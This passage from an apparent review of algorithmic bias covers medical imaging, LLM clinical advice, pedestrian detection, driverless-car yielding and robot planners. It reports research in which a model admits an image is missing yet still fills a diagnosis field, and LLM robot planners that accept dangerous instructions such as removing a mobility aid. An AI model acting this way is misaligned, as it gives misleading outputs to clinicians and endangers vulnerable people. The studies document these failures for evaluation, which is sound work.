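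Bernhardt and colleagues also pointed out that the test data may have contained the same labelling errors as the training data. Suppose that 100 women are ill and the records wrongly list 20 of them as healthy. A network that had learned to copy the doctors' errors would seem perfect, while one that recognised the disease in all 100 women would seem to make 20 mistakes. Those mistakes would look like overdiagnosis, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found underdiagnosis. Their result therefore seems more likely to come from differences in how common disease is, at least for age. Bernhardt and colleagues argued that differences in patient mix or disease frequency can be corrected for, whereas mislabelled data may have to be labelled again. They did not suggest that the networks were fair.

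Newer models show similar gaps. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained on both images and text. On MIMIC-CXR, its underdiagnosis rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with more underdiagnosis again had less overdiagnosis.

### A test of 133 models

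*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to separate ranking effects from threshold effects. The researchers used 13 published encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of several hundred numbers, and 702,206 images from ten public data sets. They left each encoder's weights unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on the numbers it produced. Pairing nine encoders with each of 13 chest X-ray findings gave 117 models, and another 16 models detected skin cancer or glaucoma. For each model, the researchers set one threshold for all patients so that the model flagged 80% of positive images in a separate validation set.

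For each model, the researchers calculated the gap in performance between the racial groups on which it did best and worst. This gap is above zero even when a model works equally well for everyone, because each group's measured performance contains some chance error. The researchers therefore resampled the patients 1,000 times to estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce, and corrected for the number of models tested. Of the chest X-ray data sets, only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record race. Each comes from one US hospital, and the researchers analysed them separately.

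| Race differences in 117 chest X-ray models | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant AUROC gap | 0 | 0 |
| Median AUROC gap (expected by chance) | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |
| Models with a significant false positive gap | 107 | 54 |
| Median false positive gap per 100 healthy X-rays (expected by chance) | 12 (4) | 6 (3) |

No racial gap in sensitivity was significant in either hospital, but the racial group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed findings. In MIMIC-CXR, this happened in 60 models, about twice as many as expected by chance. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40 without the finding, the typical model wrongly flagged 13% of Hispanic patients and 28% of White patients. Among those with the finding, it caught 50% of cases in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients. These results agree with the 2021 result that networks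 miss more disease in Hispanic patients, and suggest that this is largely due to where the threshold is set.

The researchers found little support for several other explanations. When they compared only patients from the same hospital, in the same age band and X-rayed from the same direction, 88 of the 117 models still had a significant false positive gap. The pattern was the same in 299 further models, which were built on encoders the researchers trained themselves and on one encoder with random weights. The median gap was 9.6 points with encoders trained on equal numbers of images from each racial group, and 8.9 points with encoders trained on the original mix. Missing groups could still be a cause, because the classifiers on top of the balanced encoders learned from unbalanced data.

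When the two hospitals were pooled, the AUROC gap between races was significant in 40 of the 117 models, but this result is misleading. The hospitals have different proportions of each race, so a difference between hospitals can look like one between races. Similarly, most of the gaps between insurance groups became insignificant when the researchers compared patients of the same age. But within hospitals, age groups differed significantly in AUROC in 64 models and in false positive rate in 116, so the threshold is only part of the problem for age.

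The lack of a significant AUROC gap does not rule out a real one. To see what their test could detect, the researchers added random noise to the scores of the smallest racial group. The test detected a typical gap of 0.08 64% of the time, but a gap of 0.04 only 25% of the time, even before the correction for multiple tests. It could therefore have missed moderate differences in ranking, especially in the smaller skin and eye data sets, where no AUROC gap was significant either.

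The study also used frozen encoders, so its results may not apply to networks whose developers retrain every layer, and a hospital might choose a quite different threshold. The labels come from the public data sets. If doctors had overlooked a disease more often in one group, that mistake would affect both the AUROC and the error rates, and resampling would not reveal it. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest checking each group's threshold before retraining a model, but they did not test whether changing the threshold helps.

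### Advice that changes with the patient's description

Bias can affect language models more directly, because a user may tell them who the patient is. Researchers can test for it by changing that description while keeping the medical facts the same. In the largest such experiment, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessment six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients as for others, and advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. The differences appeared in all nine models, and the medical facts did not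 justify them.

Other studies also found bias, although the affected groups vary. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that one, Qwen, estimated that women needed less pain medication. *Dr. Bias* (2025) found that models gave Indigenous and intersex patients advice that was harder to read.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha and colleagues (2026) added a short demographic description to medical questions and found that 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%) changed. They present this as a stress test, not an estimate of how often answers would change in a clinic. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a model changes its answer when the question stays the same. Young and Matthews call this the noise floor and cite a study of six models in which it ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

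Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, asked three models to diagnose a medical image that he had not attached, so they had little to go on except the description of the patient. When asked about a "skin mole" with no description of the patient, Claude Opus 4.7 declined all 100 times. When the user claimed to be a 65-year-old white man, it diagnosed melanoma 94 times. GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77% of answers about the chest X-rays of 32-year-old Black patients, while its most common answer for a white man of that age was a collapsed lung. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely made up a diagnosis.

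The models had no image and should have withheld a diagnosis, although their answers may have reflected true frequencies, since melanoma is more common in older white men and sarcoidosis in Black Americans. In 62 of its 94 melanoma answers, Claude wrote in the explanation that the image was missing but still named melanoma in the diagnosis field. Hospital software that read only that field would have passed the diagnosis on. The effect also depended on wording, as Claude declined every time when Vohra wrote "skin lesion" instead of "skin mole".

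The best-controlled study of pain treatment found no significant bias by race or sex. Young and Matthews gave 56 cases to 17 models in 24 configurations, varying only the patient's stated race and sex or a name that suggested them. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after correction for the number of tests. On the 50 clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 differences in rated pain were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The few differences that stood out within a single model favoured Black patients. The results for opioids are less precise, and an earlier part of the study could not exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points.

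These results are compatible with those of Omar and colleagues, who tested other decisions and included homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients. Young and Matthews also used one fixed question format, and the medical facts of a case almost completely determined the pain rating in their experiment, so identity could have little effect. Answers differed far more between models than between patient identities. Given the same White male patients, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%.

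## Do cars and robots perceive and treat people unequally?

Street photographs come without the ages or skin tones of the people in them, so researchers who want to compare groups have to label pedestrians by eye. A few teams have done this for public driving data sets and then counted the people missed by pedestrian detectors, networks that draw a box around each person in a camera image. They found a large gap in miss rates between children and adults, but little reliable evidence of one between skin tones. It is much less clear how far these results apply to cars now on the road.

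### Children, women at night and skin tone

*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pretrained detectors on 8,311 images from four data sets. Two annotators labelled the gender and age group of people who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them. One data set already had skin-tone labels. A person counted as detected if the detector's box overlapped the true box by more than 50%, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

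| Share of people missed (average of eight detectors) | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The paper's abstract gives the age gap as 20.14%, but the tables show that this figure is in percentage points. In relative terms, the detectors missed children 85% more often than adults. The data sets contained only 591 labelled children, compared with 19,524 adults, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because it was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and data set.

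More accurate detectors did not have a smaller gap in miss rates between adults and children. Cascade R-CNN, one of the two most accurate, missed 5% of adults and 27% of children, while PRNet, the least accurate, missed 45% of adults and 61% of children.

In daylight the detectors missed men and women equally often, but at night they missed women 3.4 percentage points more often. The difference was significant for six of the eight detectors and grew in low-contrast images. Poor light makes people harder to distinguish from the background, but this alone does not explain why the detectors missed women more often. Height and clothing could both contribute, but Li and colleagues did not test them separately. The night-time gap was clearer in one European data set than in the American one, so it may partly reflect which people were in the images.

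### The skin-tone gap that disappeared

The first version of the study reported that detectors missed darker-skinned pedestrians about 7.5 points more often than lighter-skinned ones. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) announced the result, and the press repeated it. The later version, published in a journal in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*, reports that detectors missed lighter-skinned pedestrians 0.44 points more often. Both versions list each detector's results in dry weather, so readers can see where the figure changed.

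| Share missed in dry weather | First version: lighter skin | First version: darker skin | Later version: lighter skin | Later version: darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.5% | 33.7% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| RetinaNet | 8.8% | 33.2% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| Average of the other six | 32.2% | 33.5% | 32.2% | 33.3% |
| Average of all eight | 26.1% | 33.4% | 25.5% | 25.9% |

Almost all of the original gap came from YOLOX and RetinaNet. New skin-tone labels cannot explain the change, because they would have altered the other six results too. YOLOX also missed 10% of adults in the later version, down from 28%. The researchers may have switched to stronger versions of the two networks or corrected a mistake in how they ran them, but the tables do not show which.

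The new average still hides differences between detectors. All four general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.9 points. But three of the four networks built only for pedestrians missed darker-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points.

An older study, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019), had seemed to support the first figure. It scored eight detectors on average precision, a measure out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more people and falls when it raises false alarms. When a detector's box had to overlap the true one by 75%, the average score was 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. When 50% was enough, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4.

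A box of the right size that sits a quarter of its width too far to the left has an overlap of 60%, so it passes the looser test but fails the stricter one. The detectors therefore seem to have found both groups about equally well but placed their boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people. That could matter if a car uses the box to estimate where someone is, but it is less dangerous than missing the person. The difference may also be partly due to chance. The test images contained only 100 people with darker skin, and Wilson and colleagues calculated that a score based on so few could be wrong by 17 points. However, they saw the same pattern in the larger training set.

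At 50% overlap, both studies found almost no skin-tone gap. The studies are not fully independent, because Li and colleagues reused the 2019 labels. Those labels cover only people who take up at least 10,000 pixels, since annotators could not reliably judge the skin tone of people who appeared smaller. Neither study can therefore show whether a gap exists at greater distances, where detection is harder.

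### How size, occlusion and pose produce a gap

Children are harder to detect partly because they are small. If a camera shows a one-metre-tall object as 50 pixels high at 20 metres, and a detector needs a person to be at least 50 pixels high, it will detect a 1.75-metre adult at 35 metres but a 1.10-metre child only at 22 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers the 13-metre difference in almost a second, so it has that much less time to brake for the child.

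Li and colleagues found that children's bounding boxes were smaller than adults' and that the people detectors missed also tended to have small boxes. They did not compare children and adults of equal height in the image, so size may not account for the whole gap in detection. Only 3% of the people with an age label in the test images were children. If the training images were similar, the detectors may also have had few children to learn from.

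Size does not explain every difference in how often detectors miss pedestrians. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. Human annotators had already marked which body parts were visible on each person. With a decision threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22% of people on average. The miss rate was 21 percentage points higher when an ankle, knee or hip was out of sight, 12 points higher for a wrist, elbow or shoulder, and 5 points higher for an eye, ear or nose.

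Pose mattered less, but its effects were consistent. Detectors missed people with their legs together 6.8 percentage points more often than people in mid-stride. They missed people seen from the side 3.0 points more often than people seen from the front, and 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind. People crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it. The gaps were similar among people more than 110 pixels tall in the image, so distance did not cause them.

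Such effects can create a gap between groups even when a detector works equally well for a child and an adult in the same position. Suppose it misses 15% of people whose legs are visible and 36% of those whose legs are hidden. If parked cars hide the legs of 20% of adults and 50% of children, the detector will miss 19% of adults and 26% of children.

The size of a gap also depends on the decision threshold. A general-purpose detector, YOLOv12-S, missed 6% of people when Khoshkdahan and colleagues counted every box it drew, and 31% when they counted only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5. The same change widened the gap between people standing with their legs together and people in mid-stride from 4.8 to 13.8 points. A lower threshold would narrow this gap but cause more false alarms.

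### From a missed image to a moving car

A car's cameras take many images per second, so missing someone in one image need not be dangerous. But misses are not independent. A child standing half behind a parked van, for example, remains small and partly hidden in every image until one of them moves. If misses were independent, a detector that missed a child in 44% of images would miss the child in ten images in a row less than once in 3,000 times.

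Once tracking software has detected a person, it can fill some gaps in detection by using their past positions to predict where they will be. The car in the Tempe crash kept discarding this history. Many driverless cars also carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which uses radio waves. Neither depends on daylight, so they could narrow the night-time gaps. They may help less with gaps related to body size, because a small body reflects fewer pulses than a large one at the same distance.

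The three studies tested publicly available networks on individual camera images, without tracking or other sensors. Their miss rates therefore do not measure how well a whole driverless car responds to pedestrians, and are weak evidence about deployed fleets. Waymo's cars could hardly have such a low rate of pedestrian injuries if they overlooked a quarter of all adults, but they could still miss children more often than adults.

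Jie Zhang, who worked on *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, argued in the King's College London announcement that commercial cars very probably have the same biases, because manufacturers usually build on the same open-source systems. The team did not test any commercial car, and its revised results no longer support the claim about skin tone. The concern about children is more plausible, because small pedestrians are harder for any camera-based system to detect.

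None of the three studies includes wheelchair users as a separate group, and Li and colleagues call for data sets with disability labels. The results on pose and occlusion are a reason to check how well systems detect wheelchair users, because a seated person is shorter than a standing one and does not walk, and the chair may partly hide their legs.

### Deciding whether to stop

A car can detect everyone equally well and still give way to some people less often. In one US study, Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than White pedestrians for a human driver to let them cross. Some researchers now use language models to make driving decisions, and these models learn from text written by people.

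In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for unequal treatment using 3,157 written street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They changed only the description of the pedestrian and asked four language models whether the car should stop.

Qwen-3 varied most. It stopped in 92% of scenes when the pedestrian's gender was not given, but in only 61% when the pedestrian was female. It stopped for "paralysed" pedestrians in 10% of scenes, but this figure is hard to interpret because the scenes described people about to walk across, so adding the word may have made the descriptions contradictory. Llama-3.1 stopped for wheelchair users in at least 99.6% of scenes and for "paralysed" pedestrians in 95%. GPT-4o almost always stopped, and most of its differences between groups were not significant.

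The researchers also showed street photographs to models that can process images. When a model answered that the pedestrian meant to cross and that the car needed to stop, they then asked the same model whether the car should stop. The typical rate of "yes" answers ranged from 30% for the best model to 1% for the worst. Qwen-2.5-VL answered "yes" for 7% of the people whose skin it classed as fair and for none of those whose skin it classed as dark. A model that gives contradictory answers this often is unfit to drive, regardless of who is crossing.

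These results cover single decisions about text or still images, and all the models except GPT-4o were small, with 7 to 13 billion weights. Yoldas and colleagues chose small models partly because larger ones are difficult to run inside a car. The results are a warning to developers who plan to use such models, but they do not show that any car on the road behaves this way.

### Robots that choose between people

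Robots that move around people need to detect them too. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) cites audits in which person detectors of the kind used in social robots missed children, women and darker-skinned people more often. A robot can also harm people unequally while behaving the same way towards everyone. For example, a push that a healthy adult barely notices could knock over a frail one, and a spoken "stop" protects only people whose speech the robot recognises.

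More general-purpose robots also have to work out which person or object an instruction refers to. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) examined a robot system built on CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches text. The robot was given 62 commands, such as "pack the doctor in the brown box" and "pack the criminal in the brown box", and had to follow them by putting blocks with photographs of faces into a box (Technology Networks, *Widely Used AI Model Makes Robots Racist and Sexist*).

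A face does not show whether someone is a doctor or a criminal, so these commands have no right answer, but the robot acted on them anyway. It picked women as doctors significantly less often than men, and it identified Black people as "human" less often than people of other races. Failing to identify someone as human injures nobody when a robot is putting blocks in a box, but it would be dangerous in a robot that has to keep clear of humans or search for them after a disaster. Hundt and colleagues recommended that developers pause, rework or even abandon such methods until they can show that the results are safe, effective and just.

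Azeem and colleagues then tested language models as robot planners. In a common design, the robot has a fixed list of possible actions, and the model estimates how likely each one is to help with the task. The researchers varied the description of the person in tasks such as deciding how close to approach, which facial expression to show, whom to rescue and how to help at home. Models labelled people untrustworthy when they were described as "mute" or "gypsy", but not when they were described as "able-bodied" or "European".

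The second part of the study used free-form instructions, some of them dangerous or illegal. Every model failed, and the instructions they accepted included taking away a person's mobility aid. Under the safety framework that Azeem and colleagues build on, a system that fails any such test counts as unsafe until its developers have found and fixed the cause. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their failures are weak evidence of how often current models would accept the same instructions. A robot that carries out whatever its language model approves can still be dangerous, because it has no separate safeguard if the model is wrong. Someone who needs a mobility aid to get away would be especially vulnerable to such an error.

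## Can bias be reduced before a model is deployed?

Developers can try to narrow a gap between groups by changing the training data, how the network learns from it, or, after training, the thresholds that turn the network's scores into decisions. Several methods have cut gaps by half or more, but mostly in tests on images from the same collections that supplied the training data. When a disease is more common in one group than in another, it is also mathematically impossible for an imperfect model to satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once.

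### Changing the data

The most direct remedy is to collect more examples of the people for whom a model works badly. This should help a pedestrian detector that was trained on few images of children. More examples would not have fixed the US algorithm that used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness. It needed a different target, such as the number of chronic conditions a patient has.

Collecting new data is expensive, so developers often try to increase the influence of the rare examples they already have. In reweighting, they divide each example's loss by the size of its group, so that a group with 100 images influences training as much as one with 10,000. In resampling, they show the network the rare examples more often. Neither method adds information, since the network still learns about the smaller group from the same 100 images.

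Both methods usually require someone to label the groups first. In 2019, Amini, Soleimany and colleagues, in *Uncovering and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias through Learned Latent Structure*, showed how to resample without such labels. They trained a face detector that also had to compress each face into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from them. To do this well, the network had to learn the main ways in which faces differ, such as skin tone, hair and the direction of the head. The training procedure then counted how common each value was and chose images with a probability proportional to

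1/(Q₁ + α) × 1/(Q₂ + α) × … × 1/(Qₖ + α),

where Qᵢ is the share of training faces with a similar value of feature i, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose there is one feature, and 10% of faces have the rare value. With α near 0, those faces make up half of what the network sees. With α at 0.1 they make up 36%, and with a very large α they stay at 10%.

The researchers tested the detector on photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from Africa and Europe. With the strongest correction, average accuracy across four groups (men and women with lighter or darker skin) rose from 95.1% to 97.4%. The variance between groups fell from 28.8 to 9.4 (a standard deviation of about 5.4 percentage points before and 3.1 after). Accuracy on darker-skinned men improved most clearly but stayed below that on lighter-skinned men, which Amini and colleagues attribute to the small number of darker-skinned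 men in the training set. The portraits were consistent in pose and lighting, so the test was much easier than finding a pedestrian at night.

### Changing what the network optimises

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a large group counts for more than a small one. Worst-group optimisation, usually known as GroupDRO, replaces the average with the loss of whichever group is doing worst. If θ stands for the network's weights and L₁(θ) to Lₖ(θ) for the average losses of k groups, the aim is to find

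min over θ of max(L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, Lₖ(θ)).

Suppose one set of weights gives a loss of 0.2 for a group with 90% of the patients and 0.8 for the other 10%. A second set gives 0.3 and 0.4. Ordinary training favours the first set because its average loss is lower (0.26 versus 0.31). GroupDRO favours the second because its worst-group loss is lower (0.4 versus 0.8). GroupDRO still uses each group's average loss, and Tian, Park and colleagues (2026) warn in *DuetMoE* that a good average can hide patients within the group for whom the model does badly.

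A low loss also does not guarantee similar error rates across groups at the threshold where doctors act. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, therefore added a penalty aimed at equalized odds, which means equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates in every group. In each batch of images, their procedure finds the group whose ill patients have the lowest average score. The penalty grows when the lowest-scoring of these patients score below the highest-scoring healthy patients. A second penalty does the reverse for the group whose healthy patients have the highest average score. The procedure searches groups by age, race and sex together, so narrowing the gap for one trait is less likely to widen it for another.

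To measure disparity, the researchers divided the lowest group sensitivity by the highest, did the same for false positive rates, averaged the two ratios and subtracted the result from 1. A disparity of 0 means the groups have equal rates. For example, if sensitivities range from 84% to 93% and false positive rates from 16% to 31%, the disparity is 0.29. The table shows disparities averaged over age, race and sex.

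| Training method | Disparity, glaucoma | AUROC change, glaucoma | Disparity, chest X-rays | AUROC change, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.354 | – | 0.254 | – |
| GroupDRO | 0.323 | −0.011 | 0.163 | −0.008 |
| Adversarial removal of group information | 0.290 | −0.008 | 0.154 | −0.010 |
| New penalty | 0.226 | −0.006 | 0.127 | −0.007 |

The new penalty halved the disparity on chest X-rays at little cost in ranking, but a substantial disparity remained, especially for glaucoma.

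Another recent method had less consistent results. In *Neuron Incidence Redistribution for Fairness in Medical Image Classification*, Shoby, Palmer and Kurian (2026) noticed that the internal signals most indicative of disease were also stronger in older and male patients. They added a penalty that spreads the evidence for disease over more signals and requires no group labels. On images of skin lesions, the gap in sensitivity fell from 10.8 to 0.9 percentage points between age groups and from 12.0 to 0.7 between the sexes, and AUROC rose slightly. The gap in false positives between age groups hardly changed. On glaucoma scans, the false-positive gap between age groups fell from 12.7 to 1.8 points, but the gap between the sexes grew from 2.2 to 4.8, and AUROC fell from 0.847 to 0.817. They give no margins of error. They also split the skin data by image rather than by patient, so photographs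 of one lesion may be in both the training and test sets.

### Removing information about the group

Adversarial removal trains a second network to predict a patient's group, such as race, from the diagnostic network's internal signals. It also trains the diagnostic network to detect the disease while making those predictions fail. This is meant to remove information about race from the signals, so that the diagnostic network cannot use it as a shortcut.

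*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing all group information from a network's internal signals can create bias. Suppose that 10% of one group and 30% of another have a disease. If the internal signals have the same distribution in both groups, the network must flag the same share of each. If it flags 20%, it wrongly flags at least 10% of the first group and misses sick people who make up at least 10% of the second. Whatever share it flags, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, the difference in how common the disease is.

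A less strict version requires the signals to match only among people with the same outcome, such as those who are ill, which leads to equalized odds. On Dutch census records, ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.90 and a gap in error rates of 0.05. Complete removal lowered AUROC to 0.71 and widened the gap to 0.31, while the less strict version gave 0.89 and 0.03. On a set of crime data, however, the less strict version widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.28. It can also hide real differences in severity. If one group's patients tend to arrive at a later stage of disease, the network has to represent their advanced cases in the same way as the other group's milder ones.

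### A threshold for each group

The simplest remedy is to keep the network and give each group its own threshold, which Lotfinia and colleagues did not test. In the earlier X-ray example, every score in group B was 0.5 higher than in group A, so a shared threshold of 1 caught more ill patients in group B but also flagged more healthy ones. Raising group B's threshold to 1.5 gives both groups the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate.

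Whether separate thresholds are right depends on why group B scores higher. If 10% of each group is ill, the shared threshold flags people in group A at a risk of 10% or more, but people in group B at a risk of only 4% or more. Separate thresholds correct this by flagging everyone at 10% or more. But if 23% of group B is ill, a given score already means the same risk in both groups. Separate thresholds would then flag people in group A at a risk of 10% or more, but people in group B only at 23% or more. Someone in group B with a 20% risk would get no follow-up, while someone in group A with an 11% risk would.

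Small groups make it hard to choose a threshold. If a model catches 16 of 20 ill patients from one group in a test set, its true sensitivity for that group could plausibly be between 56% and 94%. A hospital that sets a threshold from the 80% figure alone may be correcting for a difference that arose by chance. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that audits should use statistical tests for differences because single figures for small groups produce both false alarms and missed bias.

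### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

The conflict does not depend on how the scores are distributed. Suppose a model gives each patient a risk of either 50% or 5%, these figures are exactly right in both groups, and a hospital flags every patient with a 50% risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given a risk of 50% | 200 (100 ill) | 400 (200 ill) |
| Patients given a risk of 5% | 800 (40 ill) | 600 (30 ill) |
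| Share who are ill | 14% | 23% |
| Sensitivity | 71% | 87% |
| False positive rate | 12% | 26% |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet it misses ill patients more often in group A and wrongly flags healthy ones more often in group B. The hospital could lower group B's false positive rate to 12% by moving about 221 of the group's 400 high-risk patients, chosen at random, into the low-risk category. But half of those patients are ill, so 17% of group B's patients with a stated risk of 5% would then have the disease, and the model's sensitivity in that group would fall to 39%.

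Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains the conflict with an equation that holds for any yes-or-no decision:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × sensitivity,

where p is the share of the group who are ill and v is the share of flagged people who are ill. If v and sensitivity are the same in two groups but p is not, the false positive rates must differ. Chouldechova derived this during a dispute about COMPAS, software that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than White ones. Its developer replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both were right, because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the White defendants.

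Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions, which were calibration within each group, the same average score for ill people in both groups, and the same average score for healthy people in both groups. All three can hold together only if the model predicts perfectly or the condition being predicted is equally common in both groups. Meeting them approximately requires a situation close to one of these exceptions. The theorem also applies to human judges and doctors.

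A developer therefore has to choose between calibration within groups and equal error rates across groups. If doctors read the score as a probability and weigh it against other evidence, calibration within groups matters most. If a flag triggers an action automatically, the error rates are a better guide to who gets hurt. The conflict is smaller for more accurate models, because they come closer to perfect prediction.

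### Whether the gains last in other hospitals

Early results gave developers reason to be cautious about methods for reducing bias. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, compared seven methods under the same conditions on three data sets. On celebrity photographs divided into four groups, GroupDRO raised the average accuracy across groups from 80% to 89%. On images of digits with seven misleading cues, such as colour and texture, it lowered accuracy from 42% to 27%. All five methods that relied on labels for the groups or cues did worse than ordinary training on two of the three data sets. The other two did better overall, but no method was best on all three.

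*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test in medicine, with 3,456 models trained on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The rate at which ordinary models missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. GroupDRO and adversarial removal could close this gap on MIMIC-CXR images while keeping a similar AUROC. Calibration sometimes suffered, as the theorem would suggest. Among models that labelled X-rays "no finding", those with more equal error rates had less equal calibration.

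The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections. Models that ranked patients well on the original data also ranked them well elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over reliably. When models were checked for fairness across age groups in detecting fluid around the lungs, those with a small gap on the original data almost always had a small gap elsewhere (correlation 0.98). For collapsed lung and groups defined by both sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so the models that looked fairest at first tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of disease and trait, and only weakly positive in three more. One model trained on the CheXpert collection had no gap between the sexes there, but on MIMIC-CXR it wrongly labelled ill women healthy 3.2 percentage points more often than ill men.

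Yang and colleagues found smaller gaps between patient groups on data from elsewhere when they chose the models whose internal signals contained the least information about a patient's group than when they chose the models with the smallest gap on the original data. Adversarial removal of group information also gave the best average result. These findings seem to contradict those of Parikh and colleagues, but both could hold if partial removal discourages shortcuts while complete removal destroys evidence of disease. Parikh and colleagues found that most removal methods leave much of the group information in place, and they suspect that this explains earlier successes.

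Later work has not closed the gap in the evidence. Kurian and colleagues and Shoby and colleagues tested their methods only on held-out images from the training collections. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies in one field. Only 27 tested a model on data from a new centre, where accuracy typically fell by 6.4 percentage points, and only 11 compared groups of mothers. None tested a remedy for bias prospectively, that is, on patients who arrived after the researchers had settled on the method.

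### The dispute over levelling down

A method for reducing bias can make two groups equal by making one worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and argue that it is rarely justified in medicine. They imagine a system that underestimates the risk of lung cancer in Black patients. Its developers first move uncertain Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", which finds more cancers. If a gap remains, they can close it by moving some White patients from "high risk" to "low risk", but this helps no Black patient.

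Developers can make a model worse for one group without intending to. Many models satisfy an equality rule, and developers normally pick the most accurate one. Changing decisions on borderline cases reduces accuracy the least, so the chosen model usually reaches equality by raising one group's sensitivity and lowering the other's. A report that gives only the size of the gap between the groups does not show that one group's sensitivity fell.

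Suppose cancers are harder to see in one group's scans. Healthy patients score 0 on average in both groups, while ill patients average 2 in the group with clear scans and 1.5 in the other. Each group has 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, and both groups have the same threshold of 1.

| | Clear scans: cancers missed | Clear scans: healthy people flagged | Poor scans: cancers missed | Poor scans: healthy people flagged |
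|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | 16 | 143 | 31 | 143 |
| Levelling down | 31 | 60 | 31 | 143 |
| Levelling up | 16 | 143 | 16 | 278 |

Levelling down misses 15 more cancers and spares 83 healthy people a follow-up, or between five and six people for each missed cancer. A doctor who would accept nine needless follow-ups to find one cancer should reject that exchange. Levelling up finds 15 more cancers but causes 135 needless follow-ups, or nine for each cancer, which is exactly that doctor's limit. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum, such as a sensitivity that every group must reach, without worsening results for groups already above it.

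The best argument for accepting some levelling down is that follow-up appointments may be scarce. Levelling up requires about 150 more of them. If the hospital has none to spare, the 98 that levelling down frees could go to the patients with poor scans. One group's loss would then benefit the other, and Mittelstadt and colleagues exclude such cases from their objection. A defender of equality can add that a minimum gives developers no reason to improve a model once every group has reached it, whereas an equality rule keeps up the pressure to fix the poor scans. That is a good reason to make equality a goal for the next version, but a weak reason to miss cancers with the current one.

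### Using race or sex to make the decision

Separate thresholds require the hospital to know each patient's group and to treat two people with the same score differently. Supporters reply that ignoring the group does not make a model neutral. Networks can infer race from X-rays, and other records can indirectly reveal it, so removing race from a patient's file may only hide its influence. Sex can also be medically relevant, as it is for breast cancer. Tian and colleagues show that group labels can help. Their system uses a label, such as the hospital, the tumour stage or the patient's race, to choose which parts of a network process a scan. When the label was the hospital, differences between hospitals in how well the system outlined its targets were up to 30.7% smaller than with the best earlier model.

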